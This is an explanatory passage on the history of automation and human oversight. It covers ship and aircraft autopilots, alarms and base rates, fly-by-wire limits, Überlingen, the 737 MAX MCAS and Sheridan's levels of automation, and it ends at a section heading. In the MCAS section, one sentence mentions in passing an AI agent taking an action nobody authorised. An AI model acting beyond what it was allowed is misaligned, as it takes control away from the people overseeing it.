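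Other investigations blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but denied that this explained its fundamental causes. The operators had also been poorly trained, so a better indicator light might not have been enough on its own, but it would not have falsely reassured them about the critical valve.

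### The Royal Majesty's satellite receiver

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot kept it on a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

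About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna worked loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had expected a GPS failure to appear in other ways and had not programmed the autopilot to check that mark. The map on the main console looked the same as before.

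The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than a set distance, which was 200 metres on this voyage. Normally that was a useful check. But suppose that both devices start from the position *x*₀ and use the same measured velocity *v*. After a time *t*, both give

*x*₀ + *vt*

If wind and current add a drift *w* that the measurements miss, the ship is really at

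*x*₀ + (*v* + *w*)*t*

The two estimates agree, so the alarm does not sound, even though the error *wt* keeps growing. The ship drifted seventeen miles in about 33 hours, a rate of only half a knot, which put its path off course by about 2 degrees.

The officers marked their position on a paper chart every hour, which also looked like a check, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. A separate system, Loran-C, calculated the ship's position from the arrival times of radio signals from land stations, and it showed the correct position where the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since the error, growing at half a knot, would have reached about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

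The officers were "sailing the map display", in the NTSB's phrase, and they missed the last chances to notice the error, which came from outside the ship. Shortly before 7 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the correct one, marking a wreck. He couldn't check by eye because of the setting sun's glare. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy, but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported red lights on shore that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

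The NTSB attributed the accident partly to one man's failure, but also to the shipping line's training and the design of the bridge system. It thought that an automatic comparison between GPS and Loran-C might have prevented the accident. The bridge had two position estimates, a chart and an alarm, but all of them depended on the same heading and speed. This design flaw is easy to miss in an inventory of the equipment.

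### Alarms and rare events

An alarm is a sensor that sounds when its reading crosses a set threshold. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm was normally set to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but after the ship ran aground, investigators found it set to zero. The crew used that setting in port, where the alarm would otherwise have sounded continuously. Set to 3 metres, it might have warned the officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

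A more sensitive threshold catches more real events and also produces more false alarms. When the event is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real ones even if the sensor is good. Take an event that is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm that detects 99 per cent of these events but also sounds in 5 per cent of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases the results are:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
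|---|---|---|---|
| Event present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No event | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are true. The 99 per cent figure is how often the alarm sounds when the event is present. An operator who hears the alarm needs to know how often the event is present when the alarm sounds, and that depends heavily on how rare the event is. The same arithmetic applies to a program that looks for cancer in X-rays.

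An alarm that is wrong 98 per cent of the time can still be worth obeying. On these figures, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed event does more than about 51 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A needless climb uses some fuel and a few minutes, so an airliner's crew should obey a warning of high ground even at these odds. But operators who have heard fifty false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next one, or turn the alarm off.

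Another sensor can help if its errors are independent. Suppose a different alarm has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and both sound. The odds of a real event rise from 1 to 999 before any alarm to

(1/999) × (0.99/0.05)² ≈ 0.39

which is a probability of about 28 per cent. If the second alarm draws on the same sensor as the first and always sounds with it, the probability stays at 2 per cent.

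Alarms can also overwhelm people by their number. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm's silence misled the officers. The alarm had usually sounded when GPS reception failed on earlier voyages, so they came to rely on it and stopped looking for the letters on the receiver. The NTSB connects this with Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's 1980 warning about "primary/backup inversion", in which people start to use a backup alarm as their main source of information.

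### Whether more perception brings more safety

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually on a finger, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how the blood absorbs the light. During surgery, it lets an anaesthetist see the oxygen level fall before the patient's skin changes colour. This early warning seems likely to save lives.

Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a review for the Cochrane organisation, looked for randomised trials that tested this. They found five, with 22,992 patients. By far the largest, with 20,802 surgical patients, gave these results:

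| | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Patient left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| One or more complications | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The first row shows more detected cases of low oxygen with oximeters because staff without them had to rely on observation and blood tests, and missed most cases. In a smaller trial, the researchers attached oximeters to all patients but hid the readings for half of them from the staff. Low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times less common among the patients whose readings the staff could see. So oximeters helped staff find and correct low oxygen, but the patients did no better overall.

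The anaesthetists in the large trial thought otherwise. Eighteen per cent reported that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80 per cent felt safer with one. They may have been right about individual patients, but an anaesthetist who corrects a low reading never finds out what would have happened without the oximeter. Comparing the two groups reveals the effect on the average patient, and it showed that most of the extra cases would have done no measurable harm.

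The trial is much weaker evidence about disasters. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 per cent. But only seven of the deaths were possibly due to anaesthesia, three with oximeters and four without. At that rate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a halving of such deaths. The trial also took place in Danish and American hospitals with high standards of care, and an oximeter might matter more where fewer staff are watching.

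Ground proximity warning systems are meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea without realising that it is there. The United States began requiring them on large airliners in the mid-1970s. The early systems measured the height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if it was shrinking too fast, so they gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, had about 12 seconds between the warning and the impact. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew up to about a minute ahead.

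Controlled flight into terrain was once among the leading causes of death in airline accidents, and it is now rare among large airlines. The record covers many millions of flights, enough to show a change in events far too rare to study in a trial. It is weaker evidence of what caused the change, because over the same decades airlines also gained better navigation, more instrument landing systems and better training, and air traffic controllers received their own low-altitude warnings. The case for terrain warning systems is still strong, because they address this kind of accident directly and the correct response is simple and can be made immediately.

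A rough formula helps to explain why terrain warnings could save lives when oximeters made no visible difference. The benefit of an aid each time someone uses it is about

*p* × *d* × *r* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that the danger arises, *d* the extra share of cases that the aid reveals, *r* the chance that the response works, and *h* the chance of serious harm if nobody responds. In the large oximetry trial, *p* × *d* was about 7.5 per cent, but *h* was evidently small. For an aircraft descending towards a mountain, *p* is tiny, but *h* is close to 1.

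Responding to a warning is still the operator's job. In 2012 the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia heard repeated terrain warnings, assumed the stored map was wrong and switched the system off. The map was accurate, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board.

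## Autopilots and machines that act for the operator

When a terrain warning sounds, the crew still has to pull the aircraft up. In extended action, a machine makes control movements for the operator, more forcefully, quickly or persistently than a person could.

The simplest machines that act for an operator add only force. In *Ships and Aerospace*, a set of lectures on the history of control engineering, Åström notes that a helmsman pushes with 30 to 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4-kilogram bag, while a large ship's rudder can need 100,000. From the 1860s, engineers supplied the extra force with servomotors, which copy a small movement of a lever with a much stronger one, so the helmsman still chose every rudder angle.

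Other machines also choose the movement. They do it in four ways, which leave the operator with different amounts of control:

| Form | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a set state | Corrects departures from a value the operator has chosen | An autopilot keeps a heading |
| Carrying out a programmed sequence | Works through steps that someone entered beforehand | A flight computer follows a stored route |
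| Shaping or limiting commands | Changes the operator's command before it reaches the controls | An airliner stops banking at 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick |
| Overriding the operator | Acts without a command, or against one | A fighter pulls itself out of a dive |

These forms did not appear one after another. The earliest aircraft autopilot already held a set state and, in one situation, overrode the pilot.

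### Sperry's stabilizer

On 18 June 1914, Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges of an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris. HistoryNet describes three passes. On the first, Sperry held both hands in the air. On the second, his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about 7 feet out along a wing. On the third, both men stood on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty. *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), a presidential address to the Royal Institute of Navigation, adds that the crowd could see the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll an aircraft, moving to offset Cachin's weight.

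The 40-pound stabilizer was a feedback loop. Gyroscopes spinning at 7,000 revolutions a minute kept a small platform level while the aircraft tilted around it. The tilt opened valves, and compressed air pushed the ailerons or elevators to level the aircraft. A "follow-up" link from the control surfaces cancelled the signal once they had moved far enough, so a larger tilt produced a larger correction.

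Accounts differ on how steady the aircraft was. HistoryNet says it banked for a moment when Cachin stepped out, and the 1985 address says his weight did not disturb it. Invention & Technology says the wings stayed "nearly level". This fits the mechanism best, because the ailerons had to stay deflected while a man stood on one wing, and in a device of this kind only a small remaining tilt could keep them deflected.

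*Aeroplane-stabilizer*, a patent application filed the following month by Lawrence's father, Elmer Sperry, describes how the machine could override the pilot. A small fan measured the airspeed. If the aircraft became too slow to fly safely, a linkage disconnected the pilot's hand lever and put the aircraft into a glide until it regained speed. Lawrence also demonstrated this function in Paris. At normal speeds, the pilot could use the lever to correct the stabilizer without turning it off, so he did not "have to surrender entire control" and could keep the aircraft "under supervision".

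Lawrence's own patent, *Mechanical pilot for aeroplanes* (1919), let the pilot use the ordinary controls instead of a special lever. Pushing them disengaged the automatic link, and when the pilot let go, the stabilizer held the new attitude. The design also had a vane that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. When this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If the vane passed a set limit, the aircraft automatically went into a glide.

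After the Paris flight, the aviation writer William Cathcart said that the human factor could be "entirely eliminated and replaced by an unerring apparatus". Earlier tests in California had been less encouraging. Patrick Bellinger, the Navy lieutenant assigned to them, tended to grab the controls whenever the gyroscopes seemed slow. On one flight he waited too long to intervene, and the flying boat went into the water. The French military tested the stabilizer during the First World War and found that it was too heavy and interfered with the sudden manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat.

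### Why correcting the error alone overshoots

The pilot holding 270 degrees in the earlier example could set the bank equal to the heading error because the bank determines the rate of turn, so the turn stops when the wings come level. A ship's rudder instead changes the rate of turn, and a heavy ship keeps swinging after the rudder returns to the centre.

Take an idealised vessel that is 10 degrees off its heading and not yet turning, in water that offers no resistance. An automatic helmsman moves the rudder in proportion to the heading error *α*, and each degree of error produces a turning acceleration of 0.04 degrees per second per second:

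d²*α*/d*t*² = −0.04 *α*

The solution is *α* = 10 cos(0.2*t*), with 0.2*t* in radians. After about 8 seconds the error is zero and the rudder is central, but the vessel is turning at 2 degrees a second, its fastest rate. It swings through the correct heading to 10 degrees off on the other side. It keeps swinging back and forth indefinitely because the rule centres the rudder just when the turn most needs slowing.

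The cure is a second term that opposes the turn itself. Suppose that each degree per second of turn adds 0.4 degrees per second per second in the opposite direction:

d²*α*/d*t*² = −0.04 *α* − 0.4 d*α*/d*t*

| Seconds | Heading error, correcting error only | Heading error with the rate term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | 10.0° |
| 5 | 5.4° | 7.4° |
| 10 | −4.2° | 4.1° |
| 15 | −9.9° | 2.0° |
| 20 | −6.5° | 0.9° |
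| 30 | 9.6° | 0.2° |

With the rate term, the two parts of the command cancel after 5 seconds, when the vessel still has 7 degrees to go, and from then on the rudder opposes the swing. Good helmsmen do this by feel and call it "meeting" the helm. With the rate term at half strength, the vessel overshoots by 1.6 degrees. At double strength, it doesn't overshoot but is still more than 2 degrees off after half a minute.

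### Minorsky's equation and the Navy's helmsmen

Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born naval engineer working in the United States, put this on a mathematical footing in 1922. Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, sets out his argument. For small deviations, a ship obeys

*A* d²*α*/d*t*² + *B* d*α*/d*t* + *kρ* = *D*

where *A* is its inertia, *B* the water's resistance to turning, *ρ* the rudder angle, *k* the strength of the rudder and *D* the push of wind or waves. The resistance acts as a natural rate term. But as ships get larger, *B* grows more slowly than *A*. Minorsky could therefore explain why inventors had steered small vessels reasonably well by correcting the error alone and then failed on large ones.

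He also found a fault that the rate term does not cure. If the rudder angle is *nα* + *p* d*α*/d*t*, a ship in a steady wind stops swinging but settles off course, at an error of *D*/(*kn*). A wind that pushed the idealised vessel at 0.08 degrees per second per second would leave it 2 degrees off, since the rudder returns to the centre if the error disappears. Sperry's aircraft with a man on one wing had the same problem. Minorsky's remedy was to let the error and its derivatives set how fast the rudder moves, rather than its angle. This has the effect of adding up the error over time:

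*ρ* = *m*∫*α* d*t* + *nα* + *p* d*α*/d*t*

The first term grows until the error is gone, and then holds the rudder against the wind. If this term is too strong, the ship starts to oscillate again. Minorsky showed that steering is stable only if (*B* + *kp*)*n* is greater than *Am*. Engineers now call the three-term steering rule PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative, and still use it widely.

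Minorsky tried automatic steering on the battleship USS New Mexico in 1923. Bennett checked the published circuits and found that the installation had no integral term, although Chemistry World's *Keeping everything under control* presents the trial as a test of the three-term rule. The installation used the error and the rate of turn, and later the angular acceleration. Åström reports that the ship's deviations fell from about 6 degrees to 2 when Minorsky strengthened the rate term, and to a sixth of a degree when he added acceleration. The Navy then removed the equipment, and a captain later explained that the crews were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering".

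The Sperry company had more success with its gyropilot, nicknamed Metal Mike, and had installed over 400 by 1932. A company director called the mechanism for meeting the helm an "unscientific dodge" that he had been unable to analyse mathematically. In 1937 Minorsky worked out that it responded to the ship's angular acceleration. Merchant ships had relied for years on a controller that its makers could not fully explain, though in this case one engineer could analyse it with pencil and paper.

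### Longer flights and stored routes

By the early 1930s, pilots were navigating by radio, reading maps and talking to the ground while watching their instruments, and this workload led them back to the autopilot. Wiley Post insisted on installing a prototype of Sperry's new A-2 autopilot for his solo flight around the world in 1933. It flew the aircraft while he navigated and while he dozed, and he finished in under eight days. Airliners began to use the A-2 the next year. Its gyroscopes drifted too much to hold a course for hours, but it could give a pilot a break of ten or fifteen minutes.

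The C-54 that crossed the Atlantic automatically in 1947 carried out a programmed sequence of actions as well as holding steady flight. According to Åström, punched cards set which radio stations it tuned to, what course and speed it flew, and when it moved the flaps and landing gear and applied the wheel brakes. Airlines adopted the idea much later in a more flexible form. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own accelerations, without an outside signal. From the early 1980s, flight management computers combined navigation with a stored route. The crew types in the route, and the computer works out the course, climb, descent and engine power and passes them to the autopilot and automatic throttle. A Lockheed Constellation of 1943 had a crew of five, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer,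 while the Boeing 777 of 1995 needs only two pilots.

An autopilot follows the route entered into it, even when the entry is a mistake. Before the terrain warning near Cali in 1995, one of the American Airlines pilots had typed the letter R to select a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. The first R in the computer's list was Romeo, a beacon more than 100 miles away near Bogotá. The autopilot turned the aircraft left towards Romeo, out of the valley it had been descending through, and the crew took about a minute to notice. The autopilot had no means of detecting that no pilot would want to go to Bogotá at that point.

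### Landing in fog

During an automatic landing, the autopilot follows the instrument landing system's beams towards the runway. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height from reflected radio waves. At about 50 feet, the autopilot begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent, while the automatic throttle reduces power. On some aircraft, the autopilot also steers along the runway after touchdown. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers at London in June 1965. Åström reports that systems from Smiths and de Havilland had made more than 50,000 automatic landings by 1980.

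Regulators set exact limits on how bad the weather may be for a landing. The decision height is the height at which a crew must stop descending and climb away if they cannot see enough of the runway.

| Category | Lowest decision height | Least visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres |
| II | 100 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIa | 50 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | About 75 metres |

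A further category, IIIc, would allow landing with no visibility, but airlines don't use it because the aircraft could not then taxi to the terminal.

The lower the limit, the better the system must tolerate faults. If an autopilot has two channels (separate sets of sensors and computers) and they disagree, it cannot identify the faulty one, so it disconnects and leaves the aircraft steady enough for the pilot to take over. Engineers call this *fail-passive*. With three channels, two can outvote a faulty third and complete the landing, which is *fail-operational*. A crew landing with no decision height needs a fail-operational system, because a pilot who takes over at 30 feet in thick fog may see nothing to steer by.

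These rules are an example of an operating envelope, the stated conditions within which a system has been shown to work. The autopilot's envelope is wider than the pilot's in fog but narrower in crosswinds. On the Airbus A320, the usual crosswind limit for an automatic landing is 20 knots, but pilots have landed the aircraft by hand in more than 30. Fog and strong wind seldom occur together, so in practice pilots use the autopilot to land in fog and land by hand in strong wind.

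### Aircraft that no person could fly unaided

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, moving the stick sideways normally commands a rate of roll. The computers work out the aileron movement needed to produce that rate at the current speed.

This arrangement also lets designers build unstable aircraft, in which a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. Åström cites a 1955 lecture by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, who said that the Wright brothers deliberately made their aeroplane unstable and relied on the pilot to balance it. A pilot could do this because the aeroplane's motion grew slowly enough to correct. In NASA's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984, a disturbance in pitch could double in about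 0.15 seconds. Without correction, it would have quadrupled in the 0.3 seconds a quick pilot needs to react and grown a hundredfold in one second. Three computers working in parallel corrected it 40 times a second.

An X-29 pilot decided where the aircraft went but could not fly it without the computers. Switching to manual control is a sensible response to many autopilot faults, but it would have destroyed the X-29. Safety in such a design depends on keeping enough of the computers running.

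### Hard limits and soft limits

When a person and a machine give conflicting commands, the one whose command takes effect has authority. Airbus and Boeing assigned authority differently in their first fly-by-wire airliners.

In normal operation, an A320 will not exceed 67 degrees of bank or, with the flaps up, a load of 2.5 times its weight, however far the pilot moves the stick. These two limits are consistent, since a level turn at about 67 degrees needs lift of roughly 2.5 times the weight, by the earlier relation *L* = *W*/cos *φ*. The computers also hold the angle of attack below the point at which the wing would stall. Boeing's 777 has softer limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

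The case for hard limits is strongest when a crew has to escape quickly. A pilot who sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once and get nearly the best climb the wing can produce, without judging how close the plane is to a stall.

Defenders of soft limits answer that designers can't foresee every emergency. They often point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, twice what an A320's computers would allow, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. This is a good argument against a hard limit on load, but a weaker one against the other limits. The 747 got into the dive because it rolled over while the captain was dealing with a failed engine, and a hard limit on bank might well have prevented the roll.

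The landing of an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 provides evidence for both sides. The US safety board found that the limits let the captain fly very slowly without risking a stall. In the last seconds, they also softened his nose-up commands, and the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

Hard limits depend on accurate measurements. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. It had three sources for the angle of attack, but one produced bursts of false values. The software that should have rejected them let some through, and the aircraft responded to a stall that wasn't happening. Nobody has shown from accident rates that either manufacturer's approach is safer overall, since the aircraft differ in many other ways. A hard limit seems easiest to justify when almost no emergency would require crossing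 it and the system can recognise a bad sensor.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while technicians worked on the equipment. The system that alerted controllers to conflicts was running in a reduced mode, and the main telephone lines were down, so a controller at Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach Zurich.

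The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which exchange data to choose opposite manoeuvres, directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, who could not see these instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

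Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's instructions would have sent the Tupolev down while the Boeing stayed level, and the machines' would have sent one aircraft up and the other down. The disaster happened because the crews followed different sources. Germany's accident investigators partly blamed the rules, because international and company documents were unclear or contradictory about which instruction took priority. A similar conflict between instructions had brought two airliners within a few hundred feet of each other over Japan in January 2001, but it had not led to a clear worldwide rule.

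In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise. In the last half-minute before a possible collision, the system's instruction is the better one to follow. The system measures the other aircraft's position about once a second and has already coordinated a manoeuvre with the other aircraft's system, while a controller works from a slower picture and may be busy elsewhere. But the system doesn't fly the aircraft. It takes priority over the controller only through a rule that crews have learned, and the rule works only if everyone follows it.

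### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A fighter pilot who turns hard can pass out as blood drains from the brain, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with a system that pulls the aircraft up automatically. It uses a stored terrain map, as newer warning systems do, and continuously predicts the path an immediate recovery would follow. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

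The timing follows from simple mechanics. An aircraft that dives at an angle *γ* with speed *v*, and pulls up with a lift of *n* times its weight, loses a height of

(*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

if its speed stays constant. At 250 metres a second, in a 45-degree dive with *n* = 5, that is about 450 metres. Each second of delay costs another 177. A warning that allowed the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound about 350 metres higher, and pilots who fly low on purpose would hear it all the time. A machine that does the pull-up itself can wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

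The designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Pilots can override the recovery or turn the system off. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a recording the Air Force released in 2016, a student pilot passes out in a turn and the aircraft dives at more than 600 knots until the system recovers it.

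These saves are better evidence than the anaesthetists' belief that oximeters had helped them. The recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was going, and an unconscious pilot could not have changed it. The count is less certain for pilots who were only distracted, because some of them might have pulled up in time. Still, the case for giving the machine final authority is unusually strong here, because it acts briefly, in a situation where almost no pilot would want to continue, and then returns control to the pilot.

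### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines produced extra lift that made the nose rise more easily. To keep the controls feeling right to the pilot, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

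MCAS was originally much weaker. Boeing designed it for high-speed manoeuvres, and it acted only when both the angle of attack and the load were high. When test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the load condition and let each activation move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, about half its full nose-down travel. If the angle of attack still appeared too high, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it, so repeated activations could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit.

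On 29 October 2018, a vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high from take-off. Once the flaps were up, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain raised it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off. Its crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer back by hand. The motor came back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346.

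MCAS did what its designers had specified, unlike an AI agent that takes an action nobody authorised. The pilots formally had authority over it through the trim switches on the control wheel and the cut-off switches. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the fault within seconds and respond correctly. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off stall and airspeed warnings that pointed to other problems. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting off the motor. Pilots could therefore overrule MCAS, but their authority was much weaker than it appeared in the certification documents, because it depended on diagnosing an undocumented system amid several alarms.

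The closest precedent for MCAS is the vane in Lawrence Sperry's patent, which also lowered the nose based on a single measurement of the angle of attack. A century later, engineers knew from automatic landing how to use a second sensor to detect a fault, and the 737 MAX already had a second vane. Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes' readings and stays inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

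## Supervisory control and levels of automation

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to notice when MCAS went wrong and to stop it. Those tasks are part of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and intervenes when needed.

### From remote arms to airliners

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the idea of supervisory control in the 1960s through remotely operated machines. His student William Ferrell tested people controlling a mechanical arm through a time delay. They moved the arm a little, stopped, waited to see the result and moved it again. A delay of *τ* therefore adds about *Nτ* to a job that takes *N* moves. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a job of 50 moves would take more than two minutes longer there. Undersea vehicles without a cable communicate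 by sound, which takes 4 seconds to travel to a vehicle 3 kilometres away and back.

A computer at the remote site removes most of the operator's waiting. For example, it can close a gripper until a sensor detects contact, so the operator sends one instruction instead of a dozen small ones. The computer and the machine form a fast feedback loop inside a slow one between the person and the computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied this kind of control for searching the seabed and recovering objects.

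Operators who sat next to their machines were moving into the same position. Computers began to enter industrial control loops in the late 1950s, and the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In an airliner, the autopilot corrects the controls many times a second, while the crew may change its targets only every few minutes.

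### Five tasks for an airline crew

Sheridan (2021), in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, compares the operator to a manager who gives staff directives, leaves the details to them and receives summaries of the results. He divides the operator's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, all of which a crew does when using a flight management computer.

Before departure, the crew plans the flight by settling the route, the fuel and an alternative airport. Teaching means putting the plan into a form that the computer can use, by typing in the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. (It has nothing to do with training a learned system.)

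During the flight, the crew monitors the result. Suppose the aircraft is at 36,000 feet and has to descend to 3,000. On a 3-degree path it loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, so it should start down roughly 104 miles out. The pilots' rule of thumb, three miles for every thousand feet, gives 99. If the computer proposes to start at 70 miles, someone has probably typed a wrong height. The rule is crude, but pilots can work it out in their heads without relying on what was typed into the computer.

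If a thunderstorm blocks the route, the crew intervenes. The pilots can type in a new route, select a heading on the autopilot, or disconnect it and fly by hand, and each option leaves less of the work to the machine than the one before. The crew learns afterwards. For example, pilots who found the aircraft too high in a strong tailwind remember to start down earlier next time.

An error in one task often causes a problem in another. Near Cali in 1995, a pilot made a teaching error by typing the letter R, and the crew took about a minute to catch it while monitoring.

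### Fitts's list

Supervisory control leaves open which jobs the machine should do. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors addressed this question in a report on the future of air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the report's 11 comparisons between people and machines. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list literally will automate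 whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Several entries are now out of date. Computers store far more than any person can, and machine-learning systems recognize patterns in images and speech. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for this, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

Updating the entries would still leave out fatigue, motivation and cost, as well as tasks that people and machines both do well or that neither does well. De Winter and Dodou reply that critics have mistaken a theory for a design method. They think the list explains decisions that engineers have already made, since engineers generally automate a function once machines surpass people at it. That is a fair account of holding a heading, but it is less helpful for landing an airliner, which the autopilot does in fog and the pilot does in a strong crosswind.

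*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to comparing people with machines. Once engineers had made that comparison, they used training, design and automation to try to make people perform as reliably as machines.

### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale that runs in steps from full human control to full machine control. The table applies a shortened version to a crew that has to divert to another airport after a fault.

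| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the crew chooses an airport and flies there |
| 2 | Lists all the airports within range |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Flies to the recommended airport if the crew approves |
| 6 | Flies there unless the crew cancels within a set time |
| 7 | Flies there and then informs the crew |
| 8 | Flies there and informs the crew only if they ask |
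| 9 | Flies there and informs the crew only if its program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Chooses an airport and flies there without any regard to the crew |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the crew does nothing. Suppose the computer recommends 1,000 diversions, of which 990 are good, and a busy crew fails to respond to a random 200 of the 1,000 but judges the rest correctly. At level 5, the crew misses 198 good diversions by not responding. At level 6, the computer carries out those 198, along with 2 bad ones. Level 6 is therefore better unless a bad diversion does more than 99 times as much harm as missing a good one. This assumes that crews pay equal attention at both levels, which experiments on monitoring give reason to doubt.

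The scale describes what the machine does but not the rules for using it. A collision-avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb is at level 4, because it recommends one action and the pilot carries it out. But pilots must follow the instruction, so they have much less freedom than the level suggests. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

### Four stages, each with its own level

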